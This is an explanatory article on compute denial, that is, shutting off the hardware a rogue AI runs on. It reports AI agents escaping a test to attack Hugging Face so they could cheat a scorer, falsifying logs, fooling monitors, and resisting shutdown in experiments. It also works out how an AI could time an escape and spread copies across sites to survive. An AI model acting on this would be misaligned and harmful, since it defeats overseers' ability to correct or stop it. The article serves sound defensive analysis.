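# Countermeasures a rogue AI could take against compute denial

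## What compute denial is and what has to work for it to succeed

Compute denial is a proposed way of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system by disabling, disconnecting or withholding the hardware it runs on. Researchers discuss it chiefly as a response to a rogue AI, a system that acts outside anyone's control and works against attempts to regain it. An AI model is software, so it can't do anything unless a machine is running it. If the authorities could find every machine running a given model, switch them all off and keep them off, the model would stop acting, however capable it was, but most of the difficulty is in making sure no machine is missed.

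An AI chip is a processor suited to the enormous amount of arithmetic that large AI models require, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, and a copy of the file works as well as the original. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a chip or server that starts the hardware and controls its functions. A scheme for switching chips off remotely will therefore usually depend on the firmware working as intended.

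Training produces or changes a model's weights. For the largest models, it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model: a user or another program sends it an input, and the chips compute an output. Inference needs far less hardware than training. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that many more places could run a given system than could have trained it, and that those places tend to be smaller and harder to spot. A government that watches only the giant training sites would overlook many places where a rogue AI could operate.

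### Loss of control and its degrees

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February 2026, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". A chatbot that threatens a user does not meet this definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control", and covers cases from the accidental to the intentional. Others use the phrase more loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied it in November 2026 to an incident that July, in which agents being tested at the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Disagreement about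 whether loss of control has already happened is therefore partly disagreement about how to define it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The argument about monitoring depends on somebody noticing the problem early, as does compute denial.

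None of these definitions requires the AI to resist, but resistance is the property that matters for planning a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds its classification of incidents around it. The paper first separates cases where regaining control is impossible, for which no response plan can help, from cases where it is extremely costly. It then divides the costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever the responders do. In an accidental one, control is lost for structural reasons, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, or a society depending on AI so heavily that it can no longer agree to turn it off. A rogue AI falls into the adversarial category.

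The two branches need different remedies. Circuit breakers suit accidental incidents. They interrupt the runaway process automatically, like the ones that halt stock trading in a crash, and operators reset them once the process has died down. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher proposes escalation, a series of increasingly severe steps that responders each keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures in both branches into three classes by severity.

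| Class | When it applies | Against an adversarial AI | In an accidental loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The harm does not justify serious restrictions on critical infrastructure; measures reach at most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI deployed as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | The harm justifies serious restrictions | Segmenting or shutting networks, compute denial, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on compute |
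| 2 | The harm justifies a widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, with catastrophic collateral damage | Shutdowns across many jurisdictions, severing infrastructure that crosses borders |

Compute denial is a class 1 measure that involves shutting down particular computing clusters or whole regions of a cloud provider. It ranks above anything a developer can do alone in its own building and below switching off the electricity supply. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb for moving up a class is that the harm from the incident should be about as large as the harm the response would do.

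He says class 1 measures assume that the AI's survival depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach and control, and compute denial as a whole depends on that assumption. He notes that a sophisticated adversary may have spread to consumer devices or other systems outside that reach, so in an adversarial case responders have to check the assumption before they rely on it. He does not say how they would check it, because his framework leaves detection and verification aside. He thinks the assumption is most likely to hold just after a capable system becomes independent, when it still needs identifiable chips and networks and has no redundant hardware yet. He calls this period the self-exfiltration window and expects it to be short.

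### The chain that has to hold

Compute denial succeeds only if all of the following happen.

1. Somebody notices that the AI is out of control.
2. Somebody finds the hardware it is running on.
3. Somebody with the authority to do so orders that hardware off.
4. The chips actually stop.
5. The AI does not continue on other hardware.
6. The hardware stays off until it is safe to restart.

Detection can be slow. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI builds such agents and was running these ones in a test. One case is a poor basis for estimating the usual delay, but six days is far longer than it takes to copy a file.

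Locating the hardware is easy when the AI runs where its developer put it, but otherwise it may be the hardest step. The appendix on emergency shutdown in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) begins with this problem. Responders might trace an AI through its internet address, or recognise its writing with tools that detect AI-generated text. At best, this leads to a handful of data centres. If many copies are running on home computers or a network of hijacked machines, the search could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

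Ordering a shutdown requires legal authority. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently stop an escaped AI quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. If a company refuses to act, the realistic option is to go to court. Members of Congress introduced several bills between July and September 2026, including an AI Kill Switch Act that would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reported in October that a signature could be months away. In November the California governor's administration proposed letting state officials halt a model immediately, with judicial review afterwards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such power at present, and the proposal has no legal force until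 the legislature acts.

Whether the chips stop depends a good deal on who is trying to stop them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an internal system called Control Room. Before a chip cluster answers a request from a research job, it checks with a central service that the job still has permission to run. If a person or a monitoring program has marked the job as stopped, the cluster refuses the request. OpenAI says this takes at most 35 seconds and that a failure of Control Room itself also halts the output, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). Halting on failure is the right default, but the system works only on jobs that run on OpenAI's own machines and pass through its own software. Cutting a data centre's grid connection from outside is less effective. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid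 connection and kept running on backup power.

The fifth link is whether people can act faster than the AI. Colgan and colleagues write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an AI facing shutdown can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and they exclude such agents from their analysis. The measures that Barnett and colleagues list for slowing the spread are mostly preparations. Cloud providers, financial services and online job markets could check that customers are real, identifiable people. Security teams could look for weaknesses in advance, and public campaigns could urge people not to cooperate with a rogue AI.

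Keeping the hardware off is disruptive because other people need those machines. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating, from neutralisation, which removes it so that systems can safely be turned back on. Without neutralisation, a dormant copy could start running again when the power returns.

A chain of this kind is weaker than its individual links. Suppose, for illustration, that each link holds nine times in ten and that the links fail independently. All six then hold together 0.9<sup>6</sup> of the time, or about 53 per cent. Against an adversary even this estimate is too high, because the failures are not independent. Colgan and colleagues describe an agent that a mid-sized firm runs on leased data-centre space. The agent creates credentials that nobody has fully listed and sends the firm falsified logs. The firm therefore doesn't raise the alarm and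 wouldn't know what to revoke, while the developer of the underlying model has no control over the hardware. Several safeguards fail at once because one system has worked on all of them. Success then depends on how the weakest link holds up under deliberate pressure, which its average reliability does little to predict.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses AI catastrophes as sequences of steps and observes that blocking one essential step can reduce the risk of the whole pathway. This favours the defender, and compute denial is an attempt to block such a step. But compute denial also depends on a series of steps, all of which must work, so the AI can defeat it by making any one of them fail.

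### One data centre, then one data centre and somewhere else

Suppose an AI runs in a single data centre and has no copies elsewhere, and a technician notices unauthorised traffic. The company knows where the system is because it owns the building, and the manager on duty can order a shutdown without asking a court. Staff cut the mains supply and the backup generators. The chips stop, the weights stay on disk, and engineers can take as long as they need before they switch anything back on. All six links hold, and in Gruetzemacher's terms this is a class 0 response because it disturbs one facility and needs no outside help.

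The same shutdown would fail if, before the technician looked at the traffic, the AI had copied its weights to rented machines belonging to another company in another country. The responders would shut down the first site just as quickly and at the same cost, but the AI would still be running. They might not know this, because the unauthorised traffic would have stopped and the shutdown would look like a success. If they did suspect a second copy, they would have to start again at the second link, with hardware they could not identify and an owner they had no power to command.

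The second version is more than twice as hard as the first. Gruetzemacher thinks an emergency is unlikely to involve only two or three data centres. An AI that has got beyond one facility is probably running as several instances or coordinating with other systems, so he expects the necessary restrictions to increase sharply once restricting a single site is no longer enough. He offers this conjecture in a footnote, but it fits the example, because whatever allowed the AI to reach a second site would usually allow it to reach many more.

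### Data centres and personal computers

How bad the second version gets depends on where "somewhere else" is. Barnett and colleagues call shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres "relatively technically straightforward". The buildings are few and large, and they use a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator could prove to others that it had complied. It can disconnect the whole site from primary and backup power, which outsiders can confirm from the power draw if they know what generators are on the premises. It can also unplug only the AI servers, under cameras or in front of inspectors. Unplugging everything harms anyone whose ordinary computing shares the building, which is a reason to house AI chips separately. "Straightforward" describes only the engineering and assumes that the operator is willing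 or that an authority can compel it to act. Colgan and colleagues' findings on American law suggest that we can't assume such an authority exists.

Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether it is technically feasible to shut down an AI that has spread widely over personal computers. They name three approaches that might deserve research: switching off parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and pervasive cyber weapons. Gruetzemacher puts blacking out the grid in class 2 of his scale and mentions electromagnetic pulses in the same context. So if the assumption behind class 1 fails, some of the remaining options could endanger the food, water and medical care of very large numbers of people.

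The tools for controlling data centres are also more developed than those for controlling consumer computers. Barnett and colleagues graded the technical readiness of various measures in 2025. They gave the top grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remains, to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centres and restricting what happens inside them. They gave the lowest grade, meaning that not even a working prototype exists, to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. They hoped that a monitoring regime could leave consumer machines alone, but said it could not if sufficiently advanced models had already spread or if dangerous AI activities had come to need very little computing power.

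## How far AI systems have so far been able to resist being shut down

By the spring of 2026, AI agents could probably have started running without permission inside the companies that built them, but they couldn't have kept going once a company made a serious effort to stop them. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with many steps by itself, for instance by writing and running programs. This conclusion comes from the most direct study of the question so far, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

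An agent that can resist shutdown in a test may never try to do so unprompted, and one that does try may fail. METR therefore separately assessed means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards).

### METR's assessment of four AI companies

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also supplied unpublished information about how their staff used and monitored agents. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It wrote a private report for each company and then the public report.

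METR concluded that AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR added that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

"Small" here means roughly what one employee could run. An agent often works with the permissions of the person using it, so it can obtain about as much computing power as that person can. At Anthropic this was enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Running a copy this way is different from taking the weights outside the company. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic and OpenAI require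 two people to approve access to the weights, and that it knew of no such rule at Meta.

The agents fell short on judgement and stealth. METR found that they could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but did much worse when they had to plan strategically, stay hidden or anticipate an opponent's actions. An AI trying to survive a shutdown would depend heavily on these weaker skills and have few chances to learn from mistakes. In one test, Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at distinguishing 16 effective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. Another test measured the ability to earn money, which a rogue AI would need if it had to pay for its own hardware. A model was given $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and 80,000 Hours reports that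 it made nothing in any of its four runs.

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a rogue model, and he disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not cover his notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught him almost immediately if they had. The models METR tested had to do their hard thinking in a written chain of thought, so they could not plan privately as he did. Rein estimated that a misaligned model acting against the company would go undetected for a few days, or weeks at most.

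METR's conclusion about shutdown therefore applies to a company shutting down agents on its own hardware, when those agents are bad at hiding and have not copied their weights elsewhere. This is close to the easiest case for compute denial, where one owner can switch off a single data centre. The assessment gives much less information about an AI already running on somebody else's machines.

Until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could leave METR's exercise without the public being told, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Participants could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with these companies affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering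 claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, though it stands by what it published.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. Its publications on Anthropic that autumn were narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more unpublished data but dealt with the automation of AI research. In it, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The finding on shutdown is still based on the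 models from February and March.

### What agents have done without being asked

METR also keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents (mostly Anthropic's reports on its models) and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

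METR graded each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. In 25 incidents the agent did both. In five it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR believes that routine monitoring, if applied, could have caught every incident.

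That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that erased its traces would be much less likely to appear in a catalogue of known incidents. METR says it can't rule out far more severe cases that companies missed or did not report. It also found many public accounts hard to grade because they were so brief.

The catalogue is better evidence about motive. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to complete them or appear to complete them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Agents often work under a limit on computing power, and an agent trained to finish its task by almost any means has a reason to get more computing power. A small rogue deployment could begin this way even if the AI did not care about its own survival.

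### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI went much further than anything in the catalogue. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the public internet, but they got out, and some broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the sequence of events.

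| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents in a training run obtain unauthorised internet access; an internal team notices such activity at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a later test; on-call staff investigate and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
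| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents are responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert points to unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably involved, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
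| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

More than three weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the decision to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's report as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff had noticed a good deal, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand at the time that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. A shutdown plan that relies on somebody noticing a problem also needs that person to understand it and have the authority to act on it.

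*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly took part. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

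The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

OpenAI had little to do with the end of the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, ended around the start of 12 July. The researchers don't know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, three days before it announced the break-in and a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

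Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the agents because the models were running in its own test environment, even though their commands had reached other people's machines. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI shut down six workloads the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It also stopped the tests and cut outbound network access. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked away the weights. It then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. Tracking down every running version took nine days, although OpenAI owned the hardware and faced no legal obstacle.

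The incident also showed that stopping an agent does not prevent other agents from using its work. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. This did not require the earlier agents to still be running or to have copied their weights.

It also weakens the reassurance METR's catalogue offers about tampering with records. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of an action, making one command look like another. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, and the agents had to take visible steps to set them up. They saw no agent successfully rewrite a transcript afterward. They warn that they could have missed subtler falsification, which would be designed to be harder to detect.

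Their investigation has its own gaps. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation covered, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the public account of the containment comes from the company, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings.

OpenAI then slowed its training more broadly. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models intended for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent in another training run got past a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training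 of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

### Tests of self-replication

Unlike the Hugging Face agents, an AI that wanted to keep running after its developer ordered it shut down would need copies of itself on outside hardware. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills this requires. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) shows that success rates on self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

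Those tests grew out of *RepliBench* (2025), which the institute built by dividing self-replication into smaller tasks. An agent has to obtain money or computing power, get hold of model weights, install a copy on new hardware and keep it running. The tasks use controlled, simplified settings, and the agent attempts them because researchers tell it to. The models in the original study could often rent cloud servers or copy weights despite simple security measures, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute considered success under real conditions unlikely, and it had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

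An AI with a 60 per cent success rate on separate tasks could end up with a working copy much less often, because it must complete every stage in the same attempt. Suppose there are four independent stages and the AI has a 60 per cent chance at each. It would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>). The same arithmetic makes compute denial difficult, but here it helps the defender. If the AI could make ten independent attempts without anyone noticing, however, its chance of at least one success would be about 75 per cent. Early detection therefore matters even when most attempts fail, because it limits how often the AI can try again.

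### Experiments on shutdown itself

The best-known direct tests come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a few easy maths problems to solve on a test machine. Partway through, the model received a notice that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model tampered with the shutdown mechanism and stopped it from working.

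In an early round of tests, OpenAI's model o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 with one. Other models behaved very differently, and small changes in wording had large effects. Under some conditions, resistance occurred in up to 97 per cent of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

These numbers are striking, but they measure how inclined models are to resist shutdown in an artificial setting. A model could defeat only a simple shutdown mechanism on the test machine. The model ran on its developer's servers, and the experiment did not test whether it could stop the developer from turning those off.

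*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind, disputed that such behaviour shows a drive to survive. The two researchers repeated the experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its reasoning. The model seemed to be trying to finish the maths problems because it took this to be its main instruction. When they told it plainly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance disappeared.

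Palisade's later experiments complicate that explanation. Clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model. Models also resisted more often when the prompt emphasised their own survival, for example by saying that they would never run again. Some models may value continuing to exist, or they may recognise a familiar story about a machine facing death and act out the expected part. The rate of resistance alone can't show which is right. A better test would vary the threat to the model while leaving it no unfinished task. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of this sort when it assessed motive.

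The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence from outside such experiments, and it favours the task-completion explanation. Wijk and colleagues found agents that deliberately risked or ended their own runs to gather information that would help others cheat. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to an agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that second agent went on to coordinate hundreds of others. An agent concerned mainly with its own survival would be unlikely to risk or end its run to help others.

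An AI that resists shutdown only to finish its work might stop if clearly instructed to put shutdown first, whereas one that valued its own survival would have a reason to prepare long before anyone threatened it. But an AI can make itself harder to stop even if it has no wish to survive. The agents at OpenAI spent days building shared tools and handing work to successors in order to pass a test.

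## Acting before the shutdown: timing and redundant copies

An AI that learns of a shutdown only when the order goes out can respond only until its chips stop. At OpenAI, where the Control Room halts a job within 35 seconds, it would have very little time. An AI that expected the order could have spent weeks preparing, with working chips and valid credentials, while nobody was looking for it. A faster shutdown gives an unprepared AI less time to respond, but it does almost nothing about copies that a prepared AI has already placed elsewhere.

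In reply to the suggestion that people could just turn a dangerous AI off, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that an AI smarter than any human would also think of the off switch and prepare for someone to use it. This assumes a much better planner than the agents METR tested in early 2026, which did badly when they had to anticipate an opponent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found in February that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. But it also estimated that the length of task they could manage had doubled every seven months since 2019, so defenders can't count on poor planning for long.

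### The period just after escape

Gruetzemacher classifies adversarial incidents into four cases by the AI's strategic capability and its entrenchment, meaning how deeply it has embedded itself in critical infrastructure.

| | Little entrenchment | Deep entrenchment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **More capable** | Self-exfiltration window: the AI has just become independent and still depends on identifiable chips and networks | Rogue AI: the AI seeks power, prepares countermeasures against containment and may control money or physical assets |
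| **Less capable** | Nuisance rogue: the AI resists shutdown and could do significant harm, but lacks the ability or access to be hard to contain | Swarm: many unsophisticated agents copy themselves across cloud servers and consumer devices, and are hard to eradicate because they are everywhere |

Gruetzemacher keeps the name "rogue AI" for the top right-hand case, though the term as used elsewhere here covers all four.

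Compute denial is most valuable during the self-exfiltration window, whose length depends mostly on how quickly the AI can get a second set of machines running. Once those machines are running, responders may have to shut down far more than the AI's original hardware.

People can use the window only if they know it has opened. An AI that used a delay like OpenAI's six days in July 2026 to acquire hardware could be entrenched before anyone had classified the incident. The swarm is also a reason not to rely on the AI's limitations, because agents with modest abilities can become entrenched if there are enough of them.

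### Acting early or waiting

An AI still inside its developer's data centre has to weigh when to copy itself. Copying early gives it a fallback but leaves evidence, such as unusual network traffic or jobs that nobody requested, and discovery would bring the shutdown forward. It would leave less evidence by waiting, but the developer may meanwhile retire it or retrain it to have different goals.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a choice of this kind by comparing two sums. Suppose the AI receives a reward *r* in every period that it runs, and values a reward one period later at a fraction *γ* of its present worth. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *s* in each period, and its expected total is *r* / (1 − *γ*(1 − *s*)). If it seizes control, it loses a one-off amount of reward *C* and then runs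 forever, for a total of *γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*. With *γ* at 0.99 and *s* at 1 per cent, cooperating is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* − *C*. A purely self-interested AI would therefore seize control unless *C* was more than about 49 periods of reward.

Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, but defenders are trying to influence the probability of success. If the attempt instead succeeds with probability *q*, failure means immediate shutdown, and the other costs are zero, then the attempt is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds the value of cooperation divided by 99*r*.

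| Chance of shutdown per period if the AI cooperates | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 91*r* | 92% |
| 1% | 50*r* | 51% |
| 10% | 9*r* | 9% |

Better detection and a credible ability to shut off the hardware an AI escapes to both lower *q*, because more attempts fail. But a measure that makes shutdown more likely even for a cooperative AI also lowers the chance of success that the AI needs to justify an attempt. In the last row, an AI that expects to be switched off soon would make an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that a system that knows it will soon be replaced, perhaps by a better aligned model, may take significant risks.

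The threat of shutdown deters an AI only to the extent that good behaviour would avert it. Developers would find it hard to promise that it would, since companies routinely retire models that have done nothing wrong. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) treats such difficulties as commitment problems, a standard explanation in political science for why two sides fight when a settlement would leave both better off. Its main example is a shift in power. If AI capabilities keep growing, neither side can trust that a bargain struck today will hold once the balance of power has changed.

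Shifts in power also affect when an AI would act. In Saklakov's model the odds never change, so the best policy is to act immediately or never. In practice, an AI that expected to grow more capable would have a reason to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that had found a way to tamper with its own reward would hide this until it had a workable plan for taking over. If so, a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety.

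The incentive to wait reverses if the defenders are improving faster than the AI. If a company announced that much stricter monitoring would begin in three months, an AI that had been waiting would now have a deadline. Installing the same monitoring before the model is trained creates no such deadline, which is a good reason to build controls early. Still, provoking an early attempt could help the defender in some ways, because the AI would have fewer copies and a less developed plan than it wanted, and it might reveal itself while it was still within the self-exfiltration window.

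Deterrence also requires the AI to believe that people would carry out the threat. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would order the most damaging shutdowns if these could cut off food or medical care, which is partly why he recommends preparing society to withstand them. The AI must also judge its chances reasonably well, which the Anthropic models in METR's test of strategic judgement could not do. Goldstein expects such misjudgements to make conflict more likely, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side may overestimate its prospects. Good defences might therefore fail to deter an AI but still defeat it.

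Some AIs would have no reason to prepare for a shutdown. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a system that cares only about its reward within a single training episode. If no takeover is feasible for at least six months and the episode is shorter than that, the system gains nothing by helping with one. It might report other AIs' plans if it were rewarded for doing so. This is reassuring only to the extent that there is evidence the system cares about nothing beyond the episode.

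### The arithmetic of redundant copies

Suppose an AI has a working copy at each of *n* separate sites, and responders shut down each copy with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, responders shut down every copy with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, so at least one survives with probability 1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of shutting down each site | 1 site | 10 sites | 100 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
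| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A 99% success rate at each site would be exceptional in any emergency, but responders facing 100 copies at separate sites would still probably miss at least one. Each tenfold increase in the number of sites requires roughly a tenfold reduction in the failure rate to keep the AI's chance of survival the same. These estimates assume that failures at different sites are independent, which is a generous assumption in the AI's favor.

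Sites often fail together. Ten copies rented from one cloud provider may all stop on a single order, and a set of stolen credentials that lets the AI into many machines can lead investigators to all of them. In the extreme case, a stop order works everywhere 99 times out of 100 and nowhere the other time. The chance of shutting down any given site is still 99 per cent, but an AI with 100 sites survives only 1 per cent of the time, instead of the 63 per cent expected if sites failed independently. When it does survive, it keeps all 100 sites. An AI that understood this would prefer sites with different owners in different countries, and defenders would want several unrelated ways of stopping a chip, so that no single fault could disable every method.

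Each additional site also adds a chance of being caught during setup. Suppose each site carries a 1 per cent risk of discovery before the order, and that one discovery exposes the whole operation. The AI then succeeds only if nobody finds any site beforehand and at least one outlasts the shutdown. With *p* at 99 per cent, its chance of success is about 9 per cent with 10 sites and 23 per cent with 100, but only 5 per cent with 300. The chance peaks at 25 per cent, with about 69 sites.

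Detection has a large effect in this model. If the risk of discovery per site were 0.1 per cent, the AI's best chance would rise to about 72 per cent, with around 240 sites. At 10 per cent, it would fall to about 3 per cent, with nine sites. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real risks. One discovery also would not necessarily expose every other site, so an AI that kept its sites properly separate would do better. But copies that can't safely communicate find it harder to work together.

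### Survival and scale

The 63 per cent chance of survival also does not measure how much of the AI would be left. If each of 100 sites has a 99 per cent chance of being shut down, an average of one stays running. Even counting only the cases in which something survives, the average is about 1.6 sites, so the AI loses on average more than 98 per cent of its hardware.

Much of the argument over whether people could shut down a rogue AI depends on this difference. In the AI Alignment Forum post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warns that the world is approaching a point of no return and calls for a nonproliferation treaty. "Adaptation" here means that a self-replicating AI can also adjust to obstacles, including attempts to shut it down. The post started a dispute that was still going in 2026.

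Sceptics answer that such an AI would operate on the fringes of society and devote much of its effort to avoiding capture. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies while using a tiny fraction of their chips. Growth would make capture more likely, since an operation spending millions of dollars on hardware attracts police attention that a small one doesn't. They see a greater danger in misaligned models that companies deploy deliberately and give access to sensitive work.

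The opposing claim is that rogue AIs of roughly human ability could be very difficult to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. A great many suitable chips already belong to owners whom no authority tracks. The agents could work in separate cells, so that finding one would not reveal the rest, and governments have rarely managed to eliminate an insurgency or a hacker network entirely. *The Closing Window* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about leaked model weights. If the model is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster, preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. Even if only a limited group received the file, verifying that nobody had copied it further would be extremely hard.

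These positions conflict less than they appear to, because one side is discussing the chance that anything survives and the other how much would be left. Those who argue that rogue AIs could survive concede that the world could probably keep them away from most of the chip supply, and that survival alone would not enable them to take over. The sceptics mostly deny that a surviving AI would matter much.

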